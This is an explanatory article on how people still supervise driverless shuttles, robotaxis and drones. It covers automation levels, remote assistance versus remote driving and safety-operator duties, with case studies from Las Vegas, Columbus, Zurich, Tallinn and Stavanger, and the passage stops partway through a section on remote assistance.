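# Human supervision of driverless shuttles and drones: what people still do and when they could stop

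## What "driverless" and "unmanned" leave for people to do

At Tallinn Airport in Estonia, small electric shuttles carry maintenance staff and their tools between hangars with no one on board to drive or keep watch. The developer, Auve Tech, received permission to run them this way in August 2026. According to AviationPros, each shuttle still has one remote supervisor in a control room.

Human supervision of automated vehicles is the work people still do for vehicles and aircraft that nobody on board steers. They watch the machines, answer questions the software cannot settle, recover machines that get stuck and take responsibility for what happens. Passenger shuttles, delivery drones and many military drones depend on this work, but "unmanned" and "driverless" are poor guides to how much of it remains. The legal definition of "unmanned" in *Types of drone the Regulation refers to*, from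 the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires only that no pilot be on board, so it covers a hobbyist's radio-controlled glider as well as an aircraft that flies itself. "Driverless" is used even more loosely. The company Bliq uses "fully driverless" for cars in Tallinn whose automation, on the standard scale, still needs a human driver or supervisor at all times.

### Levels, operating domains and safe stops

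That scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It has six levels, which are also described in a plain-language summary chart (SAE International, 2021). Level 0 features give warnings or momentary help. Level 1 supports the driver with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both. At all three of these levels, the person remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, including detecting and responding to other road users. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. Level 4 operates within set limits and reaches a safe stop without human help. Level 5 has no such limits.

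A level describes the roles that the designers gave the system and the person, but not who is in the vehicle. Airport shuttles at Level 4 normally still carry at least one operator because regulations require it (Airside International, 2026). Strictly, the SAE scale covers only roads open to the public, so a company that calls its shuttle on a closed airfield "Level 4" is using the term outside its scope. Drones have their own scales. The one in RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* also goes up to Level 5, which no drone has reached yet, but its levels do not correspond to those for road vehicles.

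The "set limits" of Level 4 are the roads, airspace, weather, speeds and hours that the developers designed the automation to handle. Together these are called the operating domain, or the operational design domain in standards. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature that might work only in motorway traffic jams and another that might work only in a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A drone's limits include a maximum altitude, and regulators can add other limits. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a rule that the US aviation regulator proposed in August 2025 for flight beyond visual line of sight, where no responsible person can see the aircraft directly. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet, within areas the regulator has approved, and fly from designated sites with controlled access. The regulator has until 7 December 2026 to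 issue the final version, which went to a government review office in July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue its trip has to put itself into a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop at the roadside. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticizes the SAE wording using the example of a car that hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check its path to the shoulder. The most the system can then do may be to stop in the lane with the hazard lights on, and the SAE definition accepts that. The Center calls this the attainable condition and distinguishes it from the expected condition, which is whatever a sound driving system could reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle. In this example the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so a system that stops in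 the lane has failed, even if it could do no better. If the driveshaft breaks instead, no software could move the car, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected.

According to the critique, without the distinction any feature that reliably halts somewhere would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. This seems right, and it matters in a control room because a vehicle that halts in a live lane may meet the definition and still leave somebody with an urgent job. Drafters have also proposed amending a UN regulation on automated driving to replace one reference to a "minimal risk" manoeuvre with fallback to a "mitigated risk" condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026). The United Nations (2026) will treat that regulation as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object by the end of January 2027.

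### Forms of human involvement, from most to least

The most involved person is the safety operator, who rides in the vehicle, watches it and can stop it or take over. How involved the operator is can vary. Zurich Airport's *Autonomous shuttle for personnel* describes the airport's two automated staff buses, where the safety operator moved from the driver's seat to the back seat in May 2026 while people in a remote cockpit also watched the journey. In September the airport took the safety operators off the buses and gave them the cockpit job.

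In remote driving, a person still steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time, but from a distance. ERR News reported in *Estonia's first remotely operated taxi crash raises accountability questions* that a Bliq taxi in Tallinn stopped on a pedestrian crossing as the light turned red in July 2026. Its driver, about 15 kilometres away, decided to continue, and the taxi collided with a vehicle in the bus lane whose view other traffic had blocked. Bliq attributed the crash to human error. Estonian law gives a remote driver the same responsibility as a driver behind the wheel, and the Estonian regulator also required a safety operator in the car. A shuttle trial that began at Düsseldorf Airport the same month also used remote drivers in a control centre and a safety operator in each vehicle, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Rheinmetall and MIRA launch teleoperated shuttle pilot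 at Düsseldorf Airport* (2026).

In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself while a distant person sends it information or advice. The person might identify an object, interpret another road user's hand gesture or approve a manoeuvre that the software has proposed. The desk and controls can look identical to those used for remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by where the person's input enters the vehicle's system. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. The person is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, where the software can still check it, replan or override it, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. A supervisor could therefore turn a steering wheel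 to indicate that a supposed obstacle is only a shadow, and this would still be assistance if the software treated the movement as information rather than a command. EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles rest on the same idea. Under these rules, a "remote intervention operator" may not drive, and the automated system keeps driving throughout (French Ministry for Transportation, *Automated road transport safety demonstration*, 2024).

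Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, says in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that a vehicle receiving remote assistance keeps full responsibility for safe operation, and that frequent requests for help are a problem of cost. He sees a safety problem when a vehicle should request help but does not. Shi and colleagues describe another. If an assistant marks an area as drivable after the software has rejected it, the software may then ignore a real object there. Its collision avoidance is no longer reliable, so the assistant must watch continuously, whereas they consider watching optional inside the operating domain. Assistants are likely to face this situation regularly, because false obstacles are common. In Swiss road tests described in Sauvain's interview *When no one is behind the wheel*, researchers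 found that leaves or plastic bags could trigger unnecessary emergency braking.

A supervisor who only monitors can order a safe stop, release the vehicle to move again or switch the automation off, but does not give advice or drive. Monitoring appeals to operators because one person can monitor several vehicles at once but can assist or drive only one, according to the Swiss researchers' five-step scale of remote operation. An innovation manager quoted in Zurich Airport's *Automated shuttle buses now operate without a safety driver on board* (2026) expects one employee to watch several buses in future. Shi and colleagues, however, do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because they argue that people monitor effectively only when they know what they have to detect and react to.

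The person or company that answers for a vehicle while nobody watches it live is the least involved. They meet this responsibility by making decisions beforehand and examining records afterwards. For instance, the new UN regulation would require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform once in service, and would require the vehicles to store safety-relevant data, according to UN News (2026).

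### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers classify human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains how Pentagon policy applies these terms to weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected. One with a human on the loop lets an operator monitor an engagement and halt it. The policy also recognises weapons with the human out of the loop, which select and engage targets with no further human action once someone has activated them.

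The terms describe a person's role in a particular decision, which often causes confusion. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person chose its target, although it may guide itself the rest of the way. A supervisor can have both roles on the same trip. If a shuttle waits for approval before it drives around a parked lorry, the supervisor is in the loop for that detour. For the rest of the trip, the supervisor is on the loop and has just a stop button, which helps only if they notice a problem and press it in time.

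### Stopping, flying on and firing

How much time the supervisor has depends a good deal on whether the vehicle can stop. A shuttle whose software cannot interpret a scene can usually stop while the supervisor studies the camera images or sends somebody out. Stopping causes problems, though, if it blocks a road or leaves passengers in a lane with moving traffic. Zurich's buses follow a route that crosses no aircraft taxiways, so a stalled bus at least won't be in the path of an aircraft.

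An aircraft in flight has nothing equivalent. Some drones can hover, but only while the battery lasts, and a conventional winged aircraft cannot hover at all. The aircraft has to continue, return or land, and each of these needs clear air and eventually clear ground. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone* (2020) distinguishes the two designs by how they handle unforeseen events. An automatic drone follows a route that its operator set before take-off, and a remote pilot must be able to take control when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone has to cope without a pilot. EASA's rules exclude autonomous drones from the "open" category for low-risk flights because the checks there are too light for them. If an automatic drone loses its radio or data connection, known as a lost link, the pilot it relies on can no longer reach it, so its makers need to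 have programmed a response.

Human supervision of a weapon is useful only before the strike, because nobody can undo an explosion. Until then, a drone may turn back and some munitions can break off an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Pentagon policy requires weapons to complete an engagement within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

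### Four meanings of "removing the human"

When people say the human has been removed from a vehicle or weapon, they may mean any of four changes, and one can happen without the others.

The most visible change is that no one is on board. Tallinn and Zurich have made this change but kept people watching from elsewhere. Tallinn still has one supervisor for each shuttle. For drones, the lack of an onboard pilot isn't evidence of reduced supervision, because an unmanned aircraft by definition never had one.

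A larger step is to end continuous watching, so that a supervisor turns to the vehicle only when it sends a request or an alarm. This depends on the vehicle detecting its own trouble, which is where Koopman sees the danger. Engineers and lawmakers can also differ on whether constant monitoring is needed. Shi and colleagues see no need for it inside the operating domain, but Swiss law, as Sauvain reports, requires real-time monitoring of vehicles that travel with no driver on board.

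Operating without live help on request is harder still. A Level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop, but the definition of Level 4 does not require it to start again unaided. The EU rules do allow a vehicle to operate without remote help. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, the vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition once its self-checks confirm that the cause has gone, and a remote operator is necessary only if the safety concept includes one. But passengers need help too, and where there is a remote operator, people in the vehicle must be able to call the operator, who must be able to see inside and open the powered door.

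Finally, there might be no responsible person at all. US weapons policy does not go this far, even for weapons with the human out of the loop. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the US government deliberately keeps flexible. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that it does not require manual control. A person still decides to fire a missile, even if nobody is on board, watching it or able to help it in flight.

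## Moving the safety operator off a shuttle

Taking the last staff member off a passenger shuttle means reassigning or dropping every job that person did. Few of those jobs involve driving, which is one reason shuttles that drive themselves well often still have staff on board.

### A working day in Punggol

Singapore still requires a safety operator on board its automated vehicles. Sherman Seng, 24, does this job in the Punggol district for a unit of the transport company ComfortDelGro, and The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* describes his day. His shift runs from about 8 a.m. to about 6.30 p.m. and begins with vehicle checks, cleaning and a team briefing. He then drives the shuttle manually to the pick-up point, where passengers board from 9.30 a.m. Once the automation takes over, he keeps his hands off the wheel, watches how the vehicle behaves and records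 its mistakes, which may include braking abruptly, turning too sharply, leaving its hazard lights off at a stop or being "indecisive" about giving way to oncoming traffic.

Safety operators must be ready to take the controls at any time, and they have to solve minor technical problems themselves. After the rides, they report to the engineers. They also try new software versions on a test vehicle before the company installs them in shuttles that carry the public. Someone also has to deal with passengers, such as a family that insisted on boarding with a child under 1.35 metres tall and no booster seat.

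ComfortDelGro's operators train for three weeks in Guangzhou, China. Sarah Ahmad, who supervises safety operators at the rival company Grab, trained for a month and needed time to get used to sitting on the left and leaving the controls alone. The work is sedentary and demands constant attention, so Seng gets up to stretch every two hours. Tiredness is a hazard. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025), a study of eight operators, found that they had slept less than six hours before 27% of their shifts. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), operators in Singapore dispute the belief that they "sit there and do nothing".

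Punggol has a control centre as well, where one ComfortDelGro manager runs live operations for five vehicles and 12 safety operators. So far, the centre has added to the staff without replacing anyone. Ahmad has already qualified as a remote operator for when Singapore allows vehicles to run without a safety operator on board.

### Who takes over each job

Operators elsewhere do much the same work. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes the duties of a shuttle attendant in Las Vegas. The attendant received passengers, checked that the vehicle worked, opened and closed the doors, reported errors to the manufacturer's supervision centre and looked after the safety of people inside and outside. The attendant also drove the shuttle on and off a tow truck and steered it round obstacles. *Understanding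 Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses*, based on interviews and observation, sorts the work into six roles, only one of which is driving: traffic controller and road safety educator, technician, "driver", psychologist, informant and supervisor.

People still do these jobs for several reasons. Some jobs come up so rarely that the developers did not prepare the software for them. Some need hands. Others need authority, because a passenger or a police officer expects to deal with a person who can decide. Some passengers also will not trust a vehicle with no staff on board. Even *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, which studied how 119 people reacted to rides in Berlin, kept a steward on board and hid the steward's role.

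Two public bus services have removed the driver and reassigned the work in different ways. In Tampere, Finland, a bus on line 301 carries up to 12 passengers with no staff on board. *Driverless robot bus* (Tamminen, 2026) describes what replaces the operator. The bus stops automatically when it detects an obstacle, and professionals monitor it remotely in real time and can intervene. Passengers must stay seated and wear a seat belt, and they have printed instructions, an emergency call system and a continuous audio and video link to the monitoring centre. In Stavanger, Norway, the operators kept a person on board who helps passengers but does not drive, according to Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026). The bus also needs permission from its control centre before it changes lane or overtakes.

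In Japan, Hashimoto et al. took a list of bus drivers' tasks to a bus operator to work out how an automated service would cover them. The table below does something similar for a shuttle. Entries that name a city describe the service there, and the others are inferences from what the job requires.

| Job | Why automation leaves it to a person | Who does it when the seat is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trip checks and cleaning | Physical hands: software can test a sensor, but somebody has to look at the tyres and clean the cabin | Depot or roving field staff |
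| Getting the shuttle to and from its route | The roads in between may lie outside the operating domain | Depot staff, by manual driving or tow truck |
| Watching the road | Rare situations: the software can misread a scene without registering an error | Software, with remote supervisors watching in Tampere, Tallinn and Zurich |
| Emergency stops | Rare situations, with very little time | Software first; a remote supervisor sees the danger only after a delay |
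| Driving round obstacles | Some shuttles cannot leave their mapped path, and entering another lane may need someone's authority | Software with the control centre's permission in Stavanger; elsewhere sometimes field staff with manual controls |
| Restarting after a stop | Someone may have to judge whether the cause has gone; after a collision, police may have to agree | Software or a remote supervisor; field staff if the vehicle is faulty |
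| Doors and departures | Rare situations: a bag or a person blocks the door | Software, with a remote supervisor for the exceptions |
| Wheelchair users | Physical hands for a ramp that sticks or a strap that needs fastening | A helper on board, if the service keeps one; otherwise field staff by arrangement, or no one |
| Passenger conduct | Authority, and sometimes physical presence | Signs and a remote supervisor's voice; no one can step between two passengers |
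| First aid and evacuation | Physical hands | Other passengers until an ambulance arrives; a remote supervisor can only call it and give advice |
| Talking to police and other road users | Authority, and conversation at the roadside | A remote supervisor if the vehicle has an outside speaker, then field staff |
| Informing and reassuring passengers | Trust | Printed instructions and the audio and video link in Tampere |
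| Reporting software faults | A ride can be jerky or hesitant without producing an error message | Engineers who read the vehicle's data; for some faults, no one |

Physical jobs are the hardest to move off the shuttle, because a remote supervisor can see a passenger on the floor but can't lift them. An operator of driverless shuttles therefore needs field staff who can reach any point on the route in a reasonable time, and has to accept that nobody will be there for the first few minutes. Machines may take over some of the carrying. *Zurich Airport to trial self-driving wheelchairs to support passengers with reduced mobility* (Falconer, 2026) reports a trial of four such wheelchairs. Their users would still need help if a shuttle's ramp jammed.

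Cameras can send a view of the road to a control room, but a safety operator uses more than that view. Schrank (2024) distinguishes interventions that the automation requests from those that operators start themselves, for instance to abort a manoeuvre. A shuttle with no operator on board can still send requests, but an unrequested intervention depends on a person noticing the problem. A remote supervisor has less information for this than Seng, who can feel an abrupt stop and see whether a passenger is about to stand up.

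Operators also learn a particular vehicle's weaknesses. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a trial in which the shuttle drove itself successfully most of the time, but unexpected malfunctions endangered safety. As testing went on, the operators recognised patterns in the malfunctions and began to take manual control before trouble developed. This protected the passengers, but nobody found out what the software would have done on its own. The manufacturer refused to release its operating data, so the researchers had to rely on the operators' observations. Anyone who plans to remove the operator from such a shuttle should first ask the operators where and why they take over early, because a company that later dismisses them loses this knowledge.

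### When the person on board could not help

Safety operators have also failed to prevent harm while sitting in the vehicle, and they failed for different reasons in the two best-documented shuttle cases in the United States.

On 8 November 2017, its first day of public service, a small shuttle made by the French company Navya was carrying seven passengers and an attendant through downtown Las Vegas. A delivery lorry ahead was backing across the street into an alley. The shuttle's sensors detected the lorry at 45 metres, and the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres. Its software was set to stop 3 metres short of any obstacle. When the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the lorry and moving at less than one mile per hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution.

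As the lorry kept coming, the attendant and passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. The lorry's front tyre hit the shuttle eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

The shuttle had no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. To steer it or sound its horn, the attendant needed a hand-held controller, which was stored in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not intended for emergencies. That last point matched the policy of Keolis, which ran the service. But when it applied to import the shuttle, Keolis had told the US road safety regulator that trained drivers would always be in a position to take control if needed.

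According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the lorry driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away to let him finish. A contributing cause was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Afterwards, Keolis told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

The attendant probably could not have opened the compartment, switched modes and backed the shuttle away in eleven seconds. If he had already been holding the controller, he could have sounded the horn, which might have been enough. The emergency stop would not have helped because the shuttle was already stopping as designed. The danger came from standing still in the path of a driver who was looking the other way. To protect a stationary shuttle, a supervisor on board or in a control room needs a way to warn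 other people or move the vehicle, as well as a stop button. Navya's control centre in Lyon could watch the shuttle live and had the technical means to drive it, but never drove it because network delay would have made that unsafe.

On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by another French company, EasyMile, braked suddenly in the Linden neighbourhood of Columbus, Ohio, and the operator on board had no time to intervene. The shuttle was pulling away from a stop at 7.1 miles per hour with two passengers. One fell from her seat to the floor and had minor injuries, WOSU (2020) reported. Five days later, the US road safety regulator suspended 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states.

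EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), by Smart Columbus, the city programme that ran the shuttle, compares the deviation to a steering wheel slipping in a car. A set of conditions, which EasyMile called the safety chain, all had to hold while the shuttle moved, and it braked when the steering broke one of them. Smart Columbus had carried out 115 tests and exercises before the launch. EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2020).

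The comparison with trams is fair for braking, but it leaves out what passengers expect. People on a tram know to hold on, while passengers on a shuttle moving at little more than jogging speed see no reason to. The software also orders stops too quickly for an operator to veto them. In line with this, the regulator's conditions for returning to service included seat belts, more signs and an audio warning about sudden stops, as well as more training for operators. EasyMile also adjusted the safety chain, but Smart Columbus (2020) warned that the changes would reduce sudden stops without preventing all of them.

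The operator's value in Columbus was in handling what happened afterwards. An independent panel recommended that operators tell passengers what was happening and what would happen next, leave the vehicle where it was unless a supervisor or the police told them to move it, and drive it manually if it had to move. The panel also asked for a warning triangle to place on the road behind a stopped shuttle. These are all steps for a person at the scene. A service with no operator needs a remote supervisor who can speak to passengers at once and a field worker to put out the triangle.

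Tampere's compulsory seat belts address the same hazard. They can prevent a fall without anyone's help if passengers wear them. A safety operator could refuse to set off until everyone had fastened their belt, whereas a remote supervisor has to check by camera and ask.

### Zurich, stage by stage

Zurich Airport removed the operator from its two staff buses in steps over about a year and a half. At each step, the buses ran under the new arrangement without passengers before staff could ride. During those runs, a sudden stop like the one in Columbus could not have thrown a passenger to the floor.

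A shuttle of this kind can drive itself only on a route that has already been mapped. The Las Vegas shuttle's sensors recorded kerbs, lane markings, traffic lights, signs and buildings along its route, and on later trips the software compared what it detected with this record. People therefore do much of the work before automated service starts, and they have to repeat some of it when the street changes.

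Zurich Airport's project with the developer WeRide began in March 2025. Preparations included new IT infrastructure, staff training and hundreds of test drives, according to Immo-Invest's *Autonomous shuttle buses reach new test phase at the airport*. Bousfield reports in *Staff at Zurich Airport now using autonomous shuttle buses* that airport employees began riding in June 2025. At this stage, a safety operator sat behind the wheel and could steer or brake.

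In May 2026 the operator moved to the back seat. Someone sitting there cannot reach the wheel or pedals, so they can presumably control the driving only by ordering a stop. They can still talk to passengers, help them out and judge how the ride feels. The change therefore tested whether the bus could do without a person's steering while keeping nearly all the other benefits of having an operator on board. Zurich Airport limited the buses to 30 kilometres per hour and asked other drivers on the airfield to keep their distance, because the buses might brake suddenly. It also asked them to park so that the buses had enough room to pass. This is a simple way to reduce the need to drive round obstacles, and it is easier on an airfield, where all drivers work under the airport's rules, than on a city street.

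The buses began running with nobody on board at the start of September 2026, after together covering more than 15,000 kilometres. Zurich Airport had earlier planned to start these tests at the end of 2025 at the soonest. It again started without passengers and expected to readmit staff after about four weeks, but it is unclear whether they returned on schedule. The project runs until the end of 2026, and the airport and its partners are still considering whether to extend it.

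The former safety operators who now work in Zurich's remote cockpit know where on the route the buses hesitate and when they stop for a false alarm. Operators in the 2024 trial had learned the same things through experience. A newcomer to the cockpit would have to learn them without having worked on board.

### What Tallinn's 99.9% measures

Tallinn Airport's shuttles took longer to reach the same point. They entered service on 24 January 2023, according to Tallinn Airport's *Magnetic MRO started transporting workers and small packages* (2023). Magnetic MRO, an aircraft maintenance company, uses the service. Airport Industry-News' *Magnetic MRO deploys autonomous shuttles at Tallinn Airport* reported that the shuttles had an operator on board at first, and that the plan from the beginning was to replace that person with remote monitoring after a long test period. Commercial operation began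 in 2025, and permission to remove the operator came in August 2026, more than three and a half years after the shuttles entered service.

The shuttles now cover about 1,000 kilometres a week. At that rate, they take about 15 weeks to match the total distance Zurich's buses had driven by September. The developer, Auve Tech, reports an average "autonomy rate" of 99.9%. AviationPros repeats the figure without defining the term, which could mean several things.

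If the rate is a share of distance, people drive about one kilometre of the thousand each week. That could be a single trip to the workshop or 200 occasions when somebody had to move a stuck shuttle five metres, and the two cases would need very different staffing. If the rate is a share of operating time, the result depends on speed. At an average of 15 kilometres per hour, for example, 1,000 kilometres takes about 67 hours, and 0.1% of that is four minutes. If it is a share of trips, one trip in a thousand needed a person, but it is unknown why or for how long.

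None of these versions necessarily counts the supervisor's work. Approving a detour or releasing a shuttle after a stop is not driving, so the shuttle may still count as "autonomous" in the rate. Someone who watches all day without touching anything doesn't lower the rate either, and Tallinn has one such person for every vehicle. The same figure could therefore describe a service that needs almost no help or one that needs help every few minutes.

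A high rate of automated driving doesn't mean that nothing went wrong. The Las Vegas shuttle would have scored 100% by distance on the trip that ended in the collision, because the attendant never switched to manual mode. The rate can also improve when a company removes its safety operators, because an operator who takes over early to avoid trouble lowers it. To judge how much work is left for people, a reader would want the number of interventions per week, split into those the shuttle requested and those a person started. It would also help to know how long the shuttles stood still waiting for someone.

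Tallinn has moved safety operators off the shuttles, but this may save little labour until one supervisor can oversee several shuttles. Auve Tech is developing systems that would make this possible.

### City streets

Cities, unlike airports, cannot control who drives near a shuttle, and their services vary more in how far they have gone toward removing the safety operator. Stavanger began shuttle trials in a business district in 2017. A full-size, 52-passenger automated bus made by the Turkish company Karsan entered service in June 2022 with a safety driver. In 2023 its route grew to include traffic lights and a tunnel about 800 metres long. Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* reports that the Norwegian roads authority asks permit applicants for a safety case, a risk assessment and operating procedures for each route and vehicle.

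The first trip with passengers and no safety driver took place in April 2026. Gry Johansen, the head of the roads authority, said that in tests the bus had reacted to pedestrians at crossings and behaved at least as well as a good driver, according to Pplware's *Autocarro autónomo transporta pessoas pela primeira vez sem condutor na Noruega*. IceNews' *Autonomous public buses approved in Norway* (2026) reported that service for the general public would follow in May if the pilot went well. The approval covers selected sections of the route. Even there, the control centre decides on lane changes and the helper looks after passengers, so Stavanger has removed the driver but people still do two parts of the driver's job.

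The choice of streets matters at least as much as the vehicle. Stavanger has bus lanes, which Norway's transport minister thinks make automated buses easier to run. In central Gothenburg, Sweden, a tram ran into the back of a self-driving bus in May 2026, about an hour after the bus entered service. The authorities withdrew its permit, and the transport company abandoned the city-centre pilot. Its project manager concluded that traffic there was too complex for today's technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*. On a street with trams, a bus has to cope with vehicles that cannot steer around it.

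Tampere's bus has a simpler task, following a fixed route at low speed as a feeder to a tram line. It ran with a safety operator from November 2025 and without one from 24 June 2026, a date that Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) confirms. The period with an operator lasted about seven months, compared with almost four years in Stavanger. The Finnish service has gone further in one respect, as it has no helper on board and relies on the call system and the passengers.

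Atlanta and Hamburg have kept the operator. In June 2026 the company Beep began running free shuttles in Atlanta's West End, where the first route is about a mile long with four stops. WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026) reports that an attendant is always on board to take manual control and stays in touch with Beep's command centre, so "driverless" here means that no person normally steers.

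In Hamburg, registered residents have been able to book rides in automated Volkswagen vans since 15 July 2026. MOIA (2026), the Volkswagen company that runs them, puts a trained safety operator in each van and plans to use up to ten vans. Unlike the shuttles, the vans have no fixed route. They pick people up at virtual stops, which are agreed points with no physical sign, in parts of three districts. Because the vans can take more routes, they can meet unfamiliar situations in more places, which is a practical reason to keep the operator longer than on a single loop. German law also sets conditions for running the vans without an operator on board.

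### University campuses

Automated shuttles on campuses have often been temporary, although low speeds and many short trips make campuses look like an easy place to start. A Navya shuttle gave rides at the University of Wisconsin in Madison for two days in April 2018, and Sacramento State University planned to run two shuttles for 90 days in early 2019, according to the NTSB. Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) built its own shuttle, the iseAuto, and has run campus and city pilots with it since 2019. The university lists a 2021 pilot focused on removing the on-board operator, five years before Tallinn's airport received permission to do so.

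The Stavanger bus is the clearest current example of a university service without a safety driver. It runs from Gausel past the university hospital to the University of Stavanger, and the operators time its trips to the hospital's shift changes so that they can test it with people on their way to work. All passengers, including students and hospital staff, travel with the on-board helper while the control centre monitors the bus. An executive at Vy, which runs the bus, sees it as an answer to a problem the hospital and university share, which is that many people commute there every day from elsewhere.

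Atlanta's service is also due to reach a campus in autumn 2026, when its next phase extends the route north to the Atlanta University Center, a group of neighbouring colleges. If Beep keeps its present practice, an attendant with access to the manual controls will be on board.

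## Answering a vehicle's request for help

A shuttle with no one on board sometimes meets a situation its software cannot handle, and somebody in a control room has to help. Robotaxi companies have the most experience of this. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run or develop driverless vehicles about this remote help: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published their replies together, beginning with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The companies were writing to a critic, so the letters are better evidence of their intended procedures than of how well those procedures work.

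MITRE, a US research organisation whose staff gathered data at two operations centres, gives a more detached account. Its *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) breaks a request into stages and compares each with aviation practice.

### One request, step by step

A vehicle requests help when its software's uncertainty exceeds a threshold that developers set, for example because a van blocks the lane or the software cannot classify an object. Waymo sets this threshold low. In its letter to Markey, the company wrote that its cars contact a remote agent whenever more context might help, even if the software's confidence is high enough to proceed.

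A vehicle requests help only if it recognises that it is unsure, and it must then wait for the reply when waiting matters. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman describes a robotaxi that sent a crash alert to its remote centre, misjudged what had happened and moved off before anyone answered, dragging the victim.

Next, the vehicle slows or stops. Developers have indicated to Rudin and colleagues that the vehicle stands still throughout the exchange, although Motional also allows the exchange at very low speeds. A lorry on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane to ask for help. For such cases, the MITRE researchers suggest a "soft stop", in which the vehicle slows gradually while a person studies the scene. If no answer arrives in time, the vehicle pulls over and sends the request again.

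The vehicle then sends live video, its position and a prompt describing the problem, sometimes with a proposed plan. Zoox's staff can also see what the software has detected and what it intends to do. On a weak connection, the vehicle may send only basic data such as its speed and location. Nobody can judge a street scene from that data, so the developers have to program a response that needs no human input, or the operator has to send a field team.

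The two main ways to allocate requests are to assign each remote assistant a fixed set of vehicles or to put all requests in a queue for the next free assistant. Waymo uses a pool and matches each request with an agent certified for that type of question. An assistant with assigned vehicles already knows roughly where each one is and what it has been doing, while one working from a queue starts with no knowledge of the trip. A shuttle service with one short route can reduce this disadvantage cheaply by teaching everyone in the control room the route, including its roadworks and the places where the signal drops.

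The remote assistant now has to work out what is happening around the vehicle. One workplace that Rudin and colleagues describe has six monitors and a touchscreen. The upper three monitors show live video, and the lower three show the vehicle's details, incoming requests and a map. The assistant uses the touchscreen to mark points or paths for the vehicle to follow.

There is little good evidence on how long a remote assistant takes to answer a request for help. The closest evidence Rudin and colleagues offer is a meta-analysis of drivers who took over from automation while sitting in the car. They needed 2.72 seconds on average, but individual results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and holding an electronic device added 1.33 seconds. A remote assistant probably needs longer, because a driver in the car can look around and already has some sense of the traffic. The extra time is usually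 acceptable if the vehicle is standing still.

When the answer arrives, the vehicle's software checks it against current sensor data and follows, delays or refuses it. May Mobility's software can also adjust a suggested route. In a Waymo demonstration, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The assistant's screen should show whether the vehicle has accepted the guidance, since an assistant who cannot tell may send it again or assume the problem is over. Passengers also need to hear why they have stopped.

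Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests on its own while the agent is still looking and has not yet answered. When an agent does answer, the company says the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", but it does not give a more precise figure.

A person can also start the exchange by ordering a stop, changing the destination or closing an area to the fleet. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously, so they depend on passengers, police or other staff to report problems the car has missed.

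### A yes or no, a path, or the wheel

The simplest form of help is approval. The vehicle proposes a detour or an interpretation of the scene, and the assistant accepts it, rejects it or picks from a list. Approval needs little data and little training on the controls, but the assistant can only choose among options the software produces. A quick answer does not help if none of them is right or if the prompt misdescribes the problem.

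An assistant who suggests a path has more freedom. In Motional's example, a car in a busy pick-up area would otherwise wait for the traffic to clear, so an agent tells it to change lanes twice and go round. The software still drives, but the person has supplied the plan and may have overlooked something. A remote driver has to see and react continuously, so the connection must stay fast and stable for the whole manoeuvre.

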